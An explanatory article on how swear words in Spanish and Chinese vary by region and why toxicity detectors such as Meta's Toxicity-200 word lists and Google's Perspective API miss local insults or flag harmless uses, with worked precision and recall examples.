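# Regional Swearing in Spanish and Chinese and Why Toxicity Classifiers Miss It

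## Regional swearing and how toxicity detectors work

Profanity in Spanish and Chinese varies by country, region and social group. A verb that means "to take" or "to catch" in Spain means "to have sex" in Mexico, and the word for a locomotive in Beijing can be used in Taipei to criticize someone's character. Online platforms, publishers and AI developers use software to find abusive text, but it often applies one standard to a whole language. As a result, it misses some local abuse and flags some harmless talk that contains a word that is obscene elsewhere.

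Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries. The Real Academia Española (RAE) works alongside twenty-one sister academies in the Americas and the Philippines, according to the preface to its *Diccionario del estudiante* (2016).

"Chinese" covers several languages. Mandarin is the standard language in mainland China and Taiwan and an official language in Singapore. Cantonese is the everyday language of Hong Kong and much of Guangdong. Hokkien comes from southern Fujian and has many speakers in Taiwan and Singapore. People often call Cantonese and Hokkien dialects, but someone who knows only Mandarin cannot follow a conversation in either. Hokkien belongs to the Min branch, which does not descend from Middle Chinese, the medieval ancestor of Mandarin. For that reason, *Evaluating Self-supervised Speech Models on a Taiwanese Hokkien Corpus* (2023) places it further from Mandarin than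 Yue, the branch that includes Cantonese. Hokkien speakers in Taiwan write mostly in Mandarin, so Hokkien swear words appear in Mandarin sentences.

### Words that change with the place

In the undergraduate thesis *Acepciones con marcas de uso malsonante/despectivo y marca dialectal en el diccionario*, Rodríguez de la Santísima Trinidad (2019) searched the RAE's dictionary for words that are ordinary in one country and offensive in another. The thesis is useful here mainly for the entries it reproduces. *Coger* generally means "to grasp or take", but the dictionary adds a vulgar sense, "to perform the sexual act", for Central America, Argentina, Bolivia, Mexico, Paraguay, the Dominican Republic, Uruguay and Venezuela.

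Company Company (2009), in *Gramática del deseo*, dates the split to at least the late eighteenth century, when traces of the sexual sense appear in Mexican archives. In a robbery case of 1799, a court clerk wrote that a boy *cogió* the woman giving evidence, then squeezed the words *de la mano* ("by the hand") into the line twice, in smaller letters. She thinks he reread the sentence, noticed how it would sound and corrected it. Around the same time, Mexican writers began to use *tomar* and *agarrar* where a Spaniard would have used *coger*. She disagrees with the dictionary about where the sexual sense is used. She finds it in Mexico, the River Plate and a few other varieties, and calls it unknown in nearly all the rest of the Americas. The dictionary is probably more reliable on this point, because her evidence is Mexican and she mentions other countries only in passing. Anyone who builds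 a list of swear words by country will run into disagreements like this one.

*Concha* means the shell of a mollusc or tortoise, but in Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Guatemala, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay it is also a coarse word for the vulva. Rodríguez de la Santísima Trinidad imagines a Spanish visitor admiring the pretty *conchas* out loud on an Argentine beach. The RAE labels the coarse sense *malsonante*, which it uses for words that offend modesty, good taste or religious feeling. It has a separate label, *despectivo*, for words meant to belittle.

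Other entries in the thesis show that the local sense can be the milder one:

| Word | Sense in general use | Local sense | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cuchara* | spoon | vulva (vulgar) | El Salvador, Guatemala |
| *gato* | cat | servant (contemptuous) | El Salvador, Mexico |
| *pendejo* | fool | boy, teenager (vulgar) | Argentina, Uruguay |
| *polla* | penis (profane) | a bet, especially on horses | twelve countries, among them Mexico, Chile and Peru |
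| *huevón* | imbecile (contemptuous) | spirited, brave | Honduras, Nicaragua |

The dictionary also has gaps. It had no Latin American sense for *fresa* ("strawberry"), and several words had uses on web forums that the academy had not recorded.

The Chinese example is 機車 (*jīchē*). The entry *機車* in 漢典, an online Chinese dictionary, gives "locomotive" as the basic meaning, "scooter" as a Taiwanese meaning, and "hard to get along with", "a pain in the ass", or "damn!" as Taiwanese slang. According to Wiktionary's *機車*, the slang is unrelated to vehicles and is an altered form of 機歪 (*jīwāi*), itself a polite stand-in for *chi-bai*, a Hokkien word for the vulva. That makes it a minced oath, a softened profanity like the English "darn". Both dictionaries give the same slang meaning, but the derivation comes only from Wiktionary, which is written by volunteers.

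General differences between the Mandarin of Taiwan and of the mainland are easier to measure than differences in swearing. *Cross-Strait Lexical Differences* (Hong and Huang, 2013) compared two Chinese versions of WordNet, a database that groups words by concept, one from Taipei and one from Beijing. The two versions used different words for 28,898 of 99,642 concepts, about 29%, though many of the differing pairs shared a character. The researchers then counted how often 6,637 words that both versions used for the same concept appeared in news-agency text from each side. For 757 of these words, the frequencies differed by more than the average gap. The study doesn't cover profanity, since news agencies rarely swear, but it shows that the two regions can use the same word differently.

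### Who says it to whom

The effect of a swear word depends on more than place. Rodríguez de la Santísima Trinidad cites two scholars who take different views on whether the speaker matters. The lexicographer Lara holds that Mexican words such as *chingar* and *cabrón* have the same effect on hearers every time, even in isolation. Ainciburu argues that repetition weakens an insult until it becomes a verbal filler that marks the speaker as one of the group, and that a person who applies *maricón* (a slur for a gay man) to himself removes much of its contempt.

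Friends who are used to a swear word may barely notice it, while a stranger can hear the same word as an insult. Software usually processes a message as a stranger would, without that familiarity. This matters in places such as Chile, where much everyday swearing isn't meant to offend. Intent can also vary by platform. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, note that the same sentence can carry quite different intentions on Weibo, Douyin and Zhihu, three Chinese platforms with different audiences.

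### Toxicity, profanity, slurs and hate speech

Four related terms have different meanings. Toxicity, the broadest, is text that readers in a given community find abusive, hateful, threatening or obscene. Profanity is a taboo word or phrase, whether or not it targets anyone. For example, a man might shout *concha* after dropping a hammer on his foot. A slur demeans people as members of a group. *Lost in Localization* (2025) includes one in a glossary of Singapore terms, *ah gua*, a rude word for a transgender woman. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. It may contain no profanity, as in a polite post that calls for the expulsion of an ethnic minority.

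Researchers often blur these terms. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found studies that set out to measure hate speech or political incivility but used a general toxicity score without mentioning the mismatch. This confusion is especially harmful for regional language. A profanity detector needs to recognise the taboo word, but a hate speech detector also has to work out whether the writer is attacking anyone, and a word list helps little with that.

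### Three kinds of detector

The oldest method is the word list, or lexicon. A program compares each message with a list of forbidden strings and flags any match. Compilers may add notes on meaning, region or severity, but most programs ignore them and match only the spelling. Including *concha* in the list therefore flags every mention of a seashell by that name, while leaving it out lets through every Argentine insult built on the word.

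A trained classifier learns from labeled examples. Researchers first collect messages, often by searching for seed words, which are terms they expect to find in abusive text. People called annotators then label each message as toxic or not. Where they disagree, the researchers usually keep the majority label and discard the others. The program splits each message into pieces, converts the pieces into numbers, and adjusts its internal weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. It then gives each new message a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a message counts as toxic.

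Such a classifier learns about a word from the words that appeared near it and from how annotators labelled the text. Newer classifiers start from a model that has already processed large amounts of unlabelled text in many languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes how this lets developers label mostly English examples and use the resulting classifier in other languages. One well-known competition used Spanish comments to test systems trained on English labels. Those labels could not have taught a system that *coger* is vulgar in Mexico and harmless in Spain, so anything it learned about that difference came from the unlabelled text. Other developers translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the translation. If *concha* is translated as "shell", the classifier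 has nothing to flag.

The newest option is a large language model (LLM), a general text model that a user can ask in plain words whether a message is abusive. Its training text may include dictionaries, song lyrics and forum arguments about slang, so it can often list a word's regional senses on request, though it may not choose the right one for a given message. Unlike the older tools, it can also be given context, such as that the message comes from a forum in Montevideo and the writers are friends. Dan and colleagues report that LLM detectors generalise well to new material but give poorly calibrated scores, and that their safety training leaves them with assumptions about harm that fit some local norms badly.

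### Perspective API

The best-known trained classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, and further scores for insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, among others. Hartmann and colleagues reported that it covered 18 languages, handled up to 500 million requests a day and had customers that included the *New York Times*. They also found 241 research papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparison with other detectors, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter language models' training text. The other 18 were critiques.

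Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for its Perspective API and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

Several of the weaknesses that Hartmann and colleagues list are relevant to regional language. Perspective scores a text without information about the sender, the target or the conversation. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion", which leaves open which people. It did not document who its annotators were, and it retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored a large set of English prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. A Perspective score for a Mexican or Taiwanese word therefore depends on when it was taken, and from January nobody will be able to repeat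 it.

### How a local word goes wrong

The simplest reason a detector misses a swear word is that the word was not in its training data. This often happens because researchers collect examples by searching for a list of seed words. If they search for Spanish abuse using swear words from Madrid, insults peculiar to Asunción enter the data only by luck. Detectors can also miss words coined after the training data were collected, and Ren and colleagues stress that Chinese internet users keep producing new taboo words and variants.

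A harder case is a word that appears often in the training data in some other sense. *Concha*, *cuchara* and 機車 are all common and almost always innocent in text from other regions. A classifier trained on ten thousand examples of 機車 as a vehicle is likely to treat the next one as a vehicle too, and more examples of the same kind make it more likely to miss the insult.

Detectors can miss a familiar word when its spelling is unusual. Hokkien speakers in Taiwan often write informally with Mandarin characters chosen for their sound. The word behind 機車 has its own characters, 膣屄, but also appears as 雞掰, whose first character means "chicken". In Singapore people write Hokkien profanity in Latin letters or shorten it to initials, and the glossary in *Lost in Localization* lists *knn* and *ccb* as vulgar expletives. Most modern classifiers split text into frequent fragments, and a string like *ccb*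 breaks into letters that carry no meaning. Perspective's developers moved to an architecture that reads characters directly, partly to cope with odd spellings. That helps with misspelt words, but initials still have to be labelled in the training data for the model to recognise them.

The labels may also be wrong, and this failure is the hardest to notice. If three annotators from Spain don't recognise an Argentine insult and all mark the message harmless, the classifier learns that it is harmless. If the same annotators also labelled the test messages, the classifier is marked correct when it repeats their mistake. Hartmann and colleagues make a related point about Perspective, that much of the apparent evidence for its accuracy came from test sets whose labels followed the same annotation scheme as its training data. Annotators from different countries do disagree about the same messages,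 but a majority vote removes that disagreement from the training data.

Each failure needs a different fix. A local lexicon can supply a missing word or an odd spelling, but it does little for a word with two senses. For that, the detector needs examples of both senses or some indication of where the writer is. Fixing bad labels requires different annotators.

All four failures can let abuse through, and some of their causes can also make detectors flag harmless uses. A detector built on Mexican text may flag a Spaniard who wants to *coger el autobús* (catch the bus). In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, apparently because words for gay people had appeared so often in abusive comments. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which detectors flagged slurs that the target group had reclaimed and replies that argued against hate. Detectors can flag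 banter between friends too. These errors affect people who swear a lot without malice, and they are often the speakers whose variety the detector handles worst.

### Counting the errors

Researchers report both kinds of error with a few standard figures. For example, in a set of 1,000 messages, 100 might be toxic. A detector flags 80 messages, 60 of which are toxic.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are in fact toxic: 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of toxic messages that the detector flagged: 60 out of 100, or 60%. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low:

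F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The detector is right on 940 of the 1,000 messages, but a program that flagged nothing would be right on 900. Many studies give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 for the harmless messages in this example is 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.82, which makes the detector look much better than its F1 of 0.67 for the toxic ones.

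Adding *concha* to the detector's word list might catch 10 more insults but also flag 30 messages about seashells. Recall would rise to 70%, precision would drop to 58% (70 out of 120), and F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.64. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on who reads the flagged messages and what happens to them. A human moderator could approve the seashell messages in a minute, but an automatic ban would penalize the people who sent them.

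An overall score can also hide a regional failure. Suppose 20 of the 100 toxic messages in the original example depend on local words, and the detector catches 2 of those 20 and 58 of the other 80. Overall recall is still 60%, but recall for the messages that depend on local words is only 10%.

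## One word list per language: Meta's toxicity lists

In June 2022 Meta released Toxicity-200, a set of lists of offensive words and phrases in 200 languages. All varieties of Spanish share one list. The lists came from No Language Left Behind, Meta's project to build a translation system that also covers languages with little text online. The team wanted to catch an error it calls added toxicity, where a translation contains an insult or obscenity that the original doesn't. In one case, a Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur's claw was mistranslated into English as a sentence about a penis.

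### How Meta built the lists

*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team first wrote a list in English, mostly American English, which professional translators then worked from. The list covered common profanities, frequent insults and hate speech terms, pornographic terms, words used for bullying, and names of body parts associated with sex. A template gave the translator each entry's part of speech, register and domain (such as "slurs"), with a reference to a dictionary definition of the toxic sense. It also had space for plurals and conjugated verbs. If a word also had an innocent sense, the translator could instead enter a less ambiguous phrase, usually of no more than three words.

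Translators could add about forty insults that have no English counterpart, with an explanation of each, and a second translator could review the list and suggest more. The team capped the additions because without a limit they brought in too much noise. It didn't ask for unusual spellings, but translators could include them.

The finished lists have a mean of 271 entries and a median of 143. The shortest has 36 and the longest 6,078. These sizes are a poor measure of how much people swear. The Czech list, for example, has 2,534 entries largely because Czech words take many endings, and each form needs its own entry.

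The forty or so Spanish additions have to serve about twenty countries, and which words are chosen depends on where the translator and reviewer come from. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias. They also found that some translators supplied an equivalent for every English entry, even when the language had none, so the team began asking first whether one existed.

### One Spanish, two scripts for Chinese

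The project's table of languages has one row for Spanish, and a note describes the variety in its test sentences as "Latin American". That label groups Mexican Spanish with Argentine Spanish and leaves out Spain. Arabic has separate rows for nine varieties, including Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian, so the format could have held regional lists for Spanish too.

Chinese has three rows: Simplified characters, Traditional characters, and Yue (Cantonese). Hokkien has no row. None of the three is labeled by place. Mainland China and Singapore both use Simplified characters, so they share a list. Taiwan and Hong Kong both use Traditional characters.

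The script of a Chinese text can serve as a rough guide to its country. A compiler could put 機車, a Taiwanese insult that also means "scooter", on the Traditional list and leave its Simplified spelling, 机车, off the Simplified list. That would avoid flagging mainland posts about locomotives, but it would still flag Taiwanese posts that use the word to mean a scooter.

Individual entries have no country label either. The template covered domain and register but not place, and the final list contains only words and short phrases.

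### Finding the words in a sentence

The program that applies the lists, later named ETOX, looks for exact matches. It converts the text to lower case and searches for each entry. An entry counts only if it is bounded on each side by a space or by the start or end of the line, so "bass" doesn't match "ass". A later version also accepts punctuation as a boundary. The program flags a sentence if it finds at least one entry, or at least two different entries if the operator wants fewer false alarms.

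The team tried both settings on English comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels. Requiring one match gave 63% precision and 71% recall. Requiring two raised precision to 88% but cut recall to 20%. For other languages, the team machine-translated the same comments. Among languages that the translation system handled reasonably well, the one-match setting averaged 56% precision and 23% recall. Translated English comments contain few insults peculiar to Chile or Taiwan, so this test could not measure how well the lists cover regional words.

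Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the boundary rule doesn't work. The team therefore ran both the sentences and the list through SentencePiece, a program that cuts text into common fragments. Matching then depends on where the cuts fall. Cutting 他很機車 ("he's a pain") into 他, 很 and 機車 would allow a match on 機車, but a cut between 機 and 車 could prevent it.

The alternative is to search for the characters anywhere in the text. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chinese. The search finds a listed word however the text is split, but it also matches harmless words that contain it, as with "bass". The character 操, a common way to write "fuck", also appears in 操作 ("operate") and 體操 ("gymnastics").

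For *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues translated about 473,000 English sentences built from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent". Native-speaking linguists then judged whether each match with the word lists was toxic in context. All 1,827 Spanish matches were toxic. In Simplified Chinese, 29 of 49 matches were false alarms, and Traditional Chinese had no matches. The researchers left out Cantonese because of technical problems with the translations.

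The Spanish result overstates how well the list works. Nearly all the sentences describe people, so a word like *concha* is unlikely to appear in its innocent sense. The linguists also checked samples of unflagged sentences and found no misses among 271 in Spanish and two among 280 in Traditional Chinese. But they were told to count only variant forms of words already on the list, so an Argentine insult with no form on the list would not have counted as a miss.

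### Testing the lists on speech

Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of ETOX on *MuTox*, a collection of short recordings that native speakers labelled as toxic or not. It has 20,000 recordings each in Spanish and English and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages, including Mandarin. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and ETOX searched the transcripts.

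On the test recordings, the Spanish list had a precision of 41% and a recall of 33%, almost the same as the English list's 40% and 31%. A trained classifier using the same Spanish transcripts found 74% of the toxic recordings at the same precision. In Mandarin, ETOX found none of the 140 toxic recordings. The lack of spaces between words in written Chinese is a likely cause, but ETOX also scored zero in Urdu, which does use spaces, so there may be another fault.

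The lists did best on profanity, with a recall above 80%, and struggled with hate speech and threats.

The MuTox team also worked out the precision of each entry separately.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that matched at least once | 187 | 110 |
| Entries with precision above 0.4 | 110 (59%) | 59 (54%) |
| Among the best | *mierda* ("shit"), forms of *joder* ("to fuck") | forms of "fuck" and "shit" |
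| Among the worst | *tonto* ("silly"), *maldito* ("damned") | "stupid", "fool" |

By this measure, the Spanish list was no worse than the English one. But the threshold is lenient, because an entry can pass even if almost six in ten of its matches are harmless, and about one in five of all the Spanish recordings was toxic.

Forms of "fuck" and "shit" accounted for a large part of the English list's recall, while the Spanish list's recall was spread over many more words. Costa-jussà and colleagues don't explain the difference, but grammar probably accounts for some of it. English "fucking" never changes, while *jodido* has four forms for gender and number, and the verb *joder* has dozens more. Each form is a separate entry and accounts for a small share of the matches. A list that leaves out forms can miss toxic text, as the Hindi list did in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of language models for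 Indian languages, because it held mostly stems.

Geography may also play a part, since speakers from different countries use different swear words. *MuTox* reports all its Spanish results together, so it can't separate the two explanations. Either way, when dozens of words each contribute a little, losing one country's most common insult hardly changes the total.

These figures depend partly on how annotators labelled the data. They could consult Toxicity-200 while they worked, which probably made them agree with the lists more often. They were also told to ignore obscene-sounding language that wasn't directed at people, such as "school sucks!", which would lower the precision of any word that people also use to swear about things or situations.

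Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, relabelled 1,954 of the Spanish and English test recordings. Their three Spanish annotators spoke the varieties of Cuba, Spain and the River Plate. Across both languages, all three annotators initially agreed on only 66% of recordings. Regional differences may explain some of the disagreement, but so may the length of the recordings, which lasted two to eight seconds and often broke off mid-sentence.

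They then compared ETOX with three trained classifiers, one of which had access to the audio as well as the transcript. ETOX flagged a large share of the harmless recordings, and an even larger share when the speaker mentioned a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. The classifier with audio flagged few harmless recordings, and fewer when the speaker mentioned a group, but it also had the lowest F1 of the four. Correcting the transcripts by hand barely changed the rate of false alarms on recordings that mentioned groups. Better speech recognition would not fix ETOX's mistakes on these recordings, because they came from matching words without context.

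### The same word in two countries

A compiler can use figures for individual words to prune a lexicon. The compiler first collects candidates by translating another list, searching dictionaries or asking local speakers, as one Chilean team did with students. The compiler then runs the list over labelled messages and measures how often each entry matches and how often the match is toxic. Entries with high precision stay, and the others are dropped or replaced with longer phrases before the list is tested again. The No Language Left Behind team worked in much this way and warned that each round brings smaller gains.

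Listing whole phrases helps with some regional words. Including *concha tu madre*, an insult common in Chile and Peru, catches one abusive use of *concha* without flagging mentions of seashells. *Coger* is harder, because the same short phrase can be innocent in one country and obscene in another.

Suppose someone compiling a single Spanish word list has 1,000 messages containing *coger*, 500 from Mexico and 500 from Spain. Readers in Mexico find 400 of theirs obscene, and readers in Spain find 5. The word's precision is 80% in Mexico and 1% in Spain, but the compiler sees only the combined figure, 40.5%.

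| Rule for *coger* | Messages flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everywhere | 1,000 | 405 | 40.5% | 100% |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| Flag in Mexico only | 500 | 400 | 80% | 99% |

Flagging the word everywhere penalises 495 harmless messages from Spain. Removing it misses 400 obscene ones from Mexico. The combined figure also depends on the mix of messages. If *m* is the share that comes from Mexico, then:

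combined precision = 0.80 × *m* + 0.01 × (1 − *m*)

If half the messages come from Mexico, the precision of *coger* is just above a threshold of 0.4. If only a quarter do, its precision falls to about 21% and the compiler would probably drop it from the list, even though usage hasn't changed in either country.

### Adding country and severity

A country field would allow the third rule in the table, provided the software can identify where a message comes from. A platform may have a profile or a phone's regional settings to use for this, but it will still make mistakes with users such as a Mexican student in Madrid. The operator also needs a rule for messages of unknown origin.

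Local speakers would also need to check the labels. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system that rewrites toxic messages politely, and attributes some of the system's errors in Chinese and Spanish to local swear words. Its example is *vale pico* ("worthless"), which it describes as mainly Argentine, although the phrase is better known as Chilean.

Some lexicons do cover countries as well as languages. Weaponized Word has terms in more than 137 languages across 236 countries, according to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a study that used it to search a language model's training text. Only research teams that request the list can get it, and they aren't allowed to publish it, so outsiders can't easily check its entries for Chile or Taiwan.

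A severity field would help with words like *tonto*, which had low precision in *MuTox* probably because many speakers find it mild. The compiler could give *tonto* one point and *mierda* three, and an operator could flag messages that reach three. The operator of a children's game might set the limit at one. Severity would have to vary by country too, since *pendejo* can be milder in Argentina than in Mexico. Neither field would show whether two friends are joking.

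Word lists have a new use in prompts for large language models. El Attar and colleagues asked models to rewrite toxic messages in 15 languages, with and without a note of the words that matched a lexicon, which had 1,200 Spanish and 3,840 Chinese entries. They scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 for fluency, preserving meaning and removing toxicity, and multiplied the three scores. GPT-4.1-mini's average combined score rose from 0.33 to 0.41 when the prompt included the matched words. Fluency and preservation of meaning improved, but the score for removing toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74, perhaps because the model concentrated on the listed words and left other abuse in place. If so, a list without local insults could make a model less likely to remove those insults.

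Meta has moved towards trained classifiers. Its newest, OmniTOX, accepts text in 1,600 languages, though Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, tested it on only 30. On average, it had a 0.86 chance of scoring a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one, against 0.80 for the MuTox classifier. It gives each sentence a single score, with no severity or type, and the researchers warn that its training data may underrepresent culturally specific abuse. A moderator in Santiago who spots a missing insult can add it to a word list at once, whereas OmniTOX needs new labelled examples. Training it takes only about five minutes on one graphics card, so most of the work would be finding Chileans to label the examples.

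## Mexican words and Google's Perspective API

A classifier can learn to detect *pendejo*, a common Mexican curse meaning "fool" or something ruder, without a word list if its training data contains enough toxic comments that use it. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker et al., 2021) examined 73 million tweets from seven countries, including 14.6 million from Mexico, to find which local words Perspective reacted to. Perspective detected *pendejo* but almost completely missed a strong Hindi curse.

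Earlier research on bias had mostly covered a few groups for which word lists or labelled texts already existed. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a method that would also work in countries without either. They used Perspective's own scores for the first sorting, then asked local people to check the results.

### Collecting the words

In the first phase, the researchers looked for words that were over-represented in each country's tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They found 665 such words in the Mexican tweets.

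Suppose Perspective scores 1% of all Mexican tweets as toxic. If a word appears in 2,000 tweets and 200 of those score as toxic, its rate is 10%, ten times the average, and it becomes a candidate. A high rate doesn't show that the word is offensive. A politician's name could qualify because people swear when they mention the politician, and the high scores may come only from the swearing.

### Testing one word at a time

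The second phase separated a word's own effect from that of the words around it. The researchers put each candidate into the same 33 template sentences, each with a gap for the word (for example, "My neighbour is a ___"), and recorded how much it changed Perspective's score. One template wouldn't be enough, because a sentence that is already hostile leaves the score little room to rise.

Each word then had 33 score changes, and a clustering program sorted words with similar patterns into four groups. The groups ranged from words that reliably raised the score to words with little or no effect. A politician's name should have little effect, but if a curse falls in the same group, Perspective probably doesn't recognize it.

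*Pendejo* was among the words that reliably raised scores, which suggests that a classifier built in the United States won't miss every swear word from abroad. Many people in the United States know Mexican swear words and use them in English, so the word probably appeared in Perspective's training data.

The Hindi curse is the clearest miss. Perspective scored it at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97, so any operator with a threshold between those figures would have flagged only the English one. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the scores reflect the model's confidence, not severity, so the low score doesn't mean Perspective rated the Hindi curse as mild.

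Treating *pendejo* as an insult can produce false positives in Argentina and Uruguay, where the word can just mean a boy. Perspective could, for example, give a higher toxicity score to a Uruguayan's remark about the *pendejos* next door.

### Checking with local people

Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters in each country, gave each 60 words, and collected five ratings per word. The ratings therefore covered at most 300 words per country, or 45% of the Mexican candidates. The word groups broadly matched the raters' views of which words were offensive.

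Group-level agreement does not rule out individual mistakes like the Hindi curse. Five raters are also few for a word whose force depends on who says it.

Outsiders could send text to Perspective and read the scores, but they couldn't inspect the labels it was trained on. The researchers therefore analysed a second model, trained on a dataset with known labels. They also ran preliminary experiments to reduce the bias.

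Jigsaw also used template sentences, but to test whether the model it launched in 2021 gave harmless sentences high scores because they named a group of people. Native speakers wrote templates in 12 languages, and Lees, Sorensen and colleagues generated about 2 million sentences from them (*A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022). With some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the model did no better than chance at ranking toxic sentences without the word above harmless sentences with it. Spanish wasn't one of the 12 languages, and even if it had been, a test built around the names of groups would reveal little about regional swear words.

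### Curses the method cannot find

The first phase takes its candidates from tweets that Perspective already scored as toxic, so it can miss curses that Perspective doesn't detect. A tweet containing such a curse will score as toxic only if something else in it raises the score, such as an insult that Perspective does detect. A curse that never appears beside a recognised one never becomes a candidate and is never tested with the templates.

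Offensive words with a common innocent sense are hard to find for a related reason. *Gato* usually means "cat", but in Mexico it is also a contemptuous word for a servant. Suppose 20,000 tweets contain the word, 300 of them use it as an insult, and Perspective scores 60 of those 300 as toxic because they contain other insults. If 1% of the remaining 19,700 also score as toxic, the total is 257, or about 1.3% of the 20,000. That is barely above the average of 1%, so the word would probably not stand out.

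| Imagined word | Tweets containing it | Scored as toxic | Likely to become a candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curse that often appears beside known insults | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | Yes |
| *Gato* | 20,000 | 257 (1.3%) | Probably not |
| Unknown curse that appears without other insults | 2,000 | 0 | No |

The method can thus show that Perspective misses a particular word, as it did with the Hindi curse, but it can give only a minimum for how many words Perspective misses. The share of the 665 candidates that raised scores also doesn't measure how much Mexican profanity Perspective detects, because the words it detects were more likely to become candidates.

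The choice of countries also limits the result. Ghosh and colleagues studied places where many people tweet in English. Mexicans who tweet in English may be richer, younger or closer to the United States than most Mexicans, and the Spanish words they use may be the ones Americans know best.

### Which Spanish Perspective learned

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Spanish as a single entry among its languages. Work on the Spanish model began with *El País*, a newspaper in Madrid. Delgado (2019), in *How El País used AI to make their comments section less toxic*, writes that the aim was to train the model on the more than 300,000 comments the paper's readers post each month. According to VentureBeat's *Alphabet's Jigsaw expands AI-powered toxic comment detection technology to Spanish*, Jigsaw spent a year working on the paper's comment archive and expected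 the model to learn the language's "linguistic nuances" from it.

*El País* has many readers in Latin America, so the comments weren't all from Spain. But people who comment on a serious newspaper's moderated site probably use a narrower range of insults than people on Twitter. If a model were trained mainly on their comments, most uses of *coger* in its training data would probably have the innocent sense.

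*El País* used the scores to warn commenters before they posted and invite them to rewrite. Delgado reports that average toxicity fell by 7% and the number of comments rose by 19%. If that average is based on Perspective's scores, part of the fall could come from people who swapped an insult the model detects for one it misses.

### Two languages in one message

The good result for *pendejo* may reflect Perspective's English model more than its Spanish one, because the insult appeared in an English tweet. Until late 2021 Perspective used a separate model for each language. Lees and colleagues tested this older system on comments that had at least a quarter of their text in each of two or more languages. Software identified the main language of each comment, and Perspective applied the model for that language. A mostly English tweet containing *pendejo* would likewise go to the English model.

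The older system had a 0.75 chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one on one set of mixed comments, and a 0.72 chance on another. A single new model for all the languages reached 0.94 and 0.90. The comparison is a little unfair to the older system, which didn't support some of the languages and treated comments in them as English.

Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021, a month after Ghosh and colleagues published their study. It covered ten additional languages, including Hinglish, which is Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English. In Jigsaw's tests, the model ranked a toxic Hinglish comment above a harmless one 97% of the time. That result doesn't show how the new model scores the curse from the study, but it makes the earlier score of 0.10 a poor guide to later versions. Hartmann and colleagues still repeat the 0.10 score in the present tense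 in 2026.

The launch didn't affect languages that Perspective already supported, including Spanish, though Jigsaw planned to move those to the new model over time. The new design didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar words either. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that, in tests, Perspective detected only 5.92% of unsafe sentences containing Chinese neologisms.

Ahead of the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new detector with Perspective on the same texts. After the shutdown, they won't be able to put another Mexican word into the 33 templates and get Perspective's scores for it.

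### When a higher score is high enough

A word can raise Perspective's score without raising it past the operator's threshold. *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024) shows how much the threshold matters in Spanish, though its tweets come from Argentina and Chile, not Mexico. González-Bustamante had native Spanish speakers label 500 tweets from each country about protests and compared their labels with Perspective's at two thresholds. He also tested several language models, including GPT-4o.

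His published rates imply that about 534 of the 1,000 tweets were toxic. The counts below follow from the same rates.

| Detector | Toxic tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.55 | about 427 | about 11 | 97.5% | 80.0% | 0.879 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.70 | about 290 | 0 | 100% | 54.3% | 0.704 |
| GPT-4o | about 529 | about 191 | 73.5% | 99.1% | 0.844 |

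Lowering Perspective's threshold from 0.70 to 0.55 caught about 137 more toxic tweets and added only 11 false alarms. Its F1 rank rose from last to first among the detectors tested. Someone who used only the higher threshold might have concluded that Perspective handled South American Spanish badly, when the threshold caused much of the problem. GPT-4o missed almost no toxic tweets but flagged many more harmless ones.

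The test favoured Perspective in two ways. The annotators used Perspective's definition of toxicity, and González-Bustamante chose the tweets by their Perspective scores, taking equal numbers from five bands. Only 200 tweets came from the lowest band (scores up to 0.20), where a tweet would fall if its only insult was a word Perspective failed to detect.

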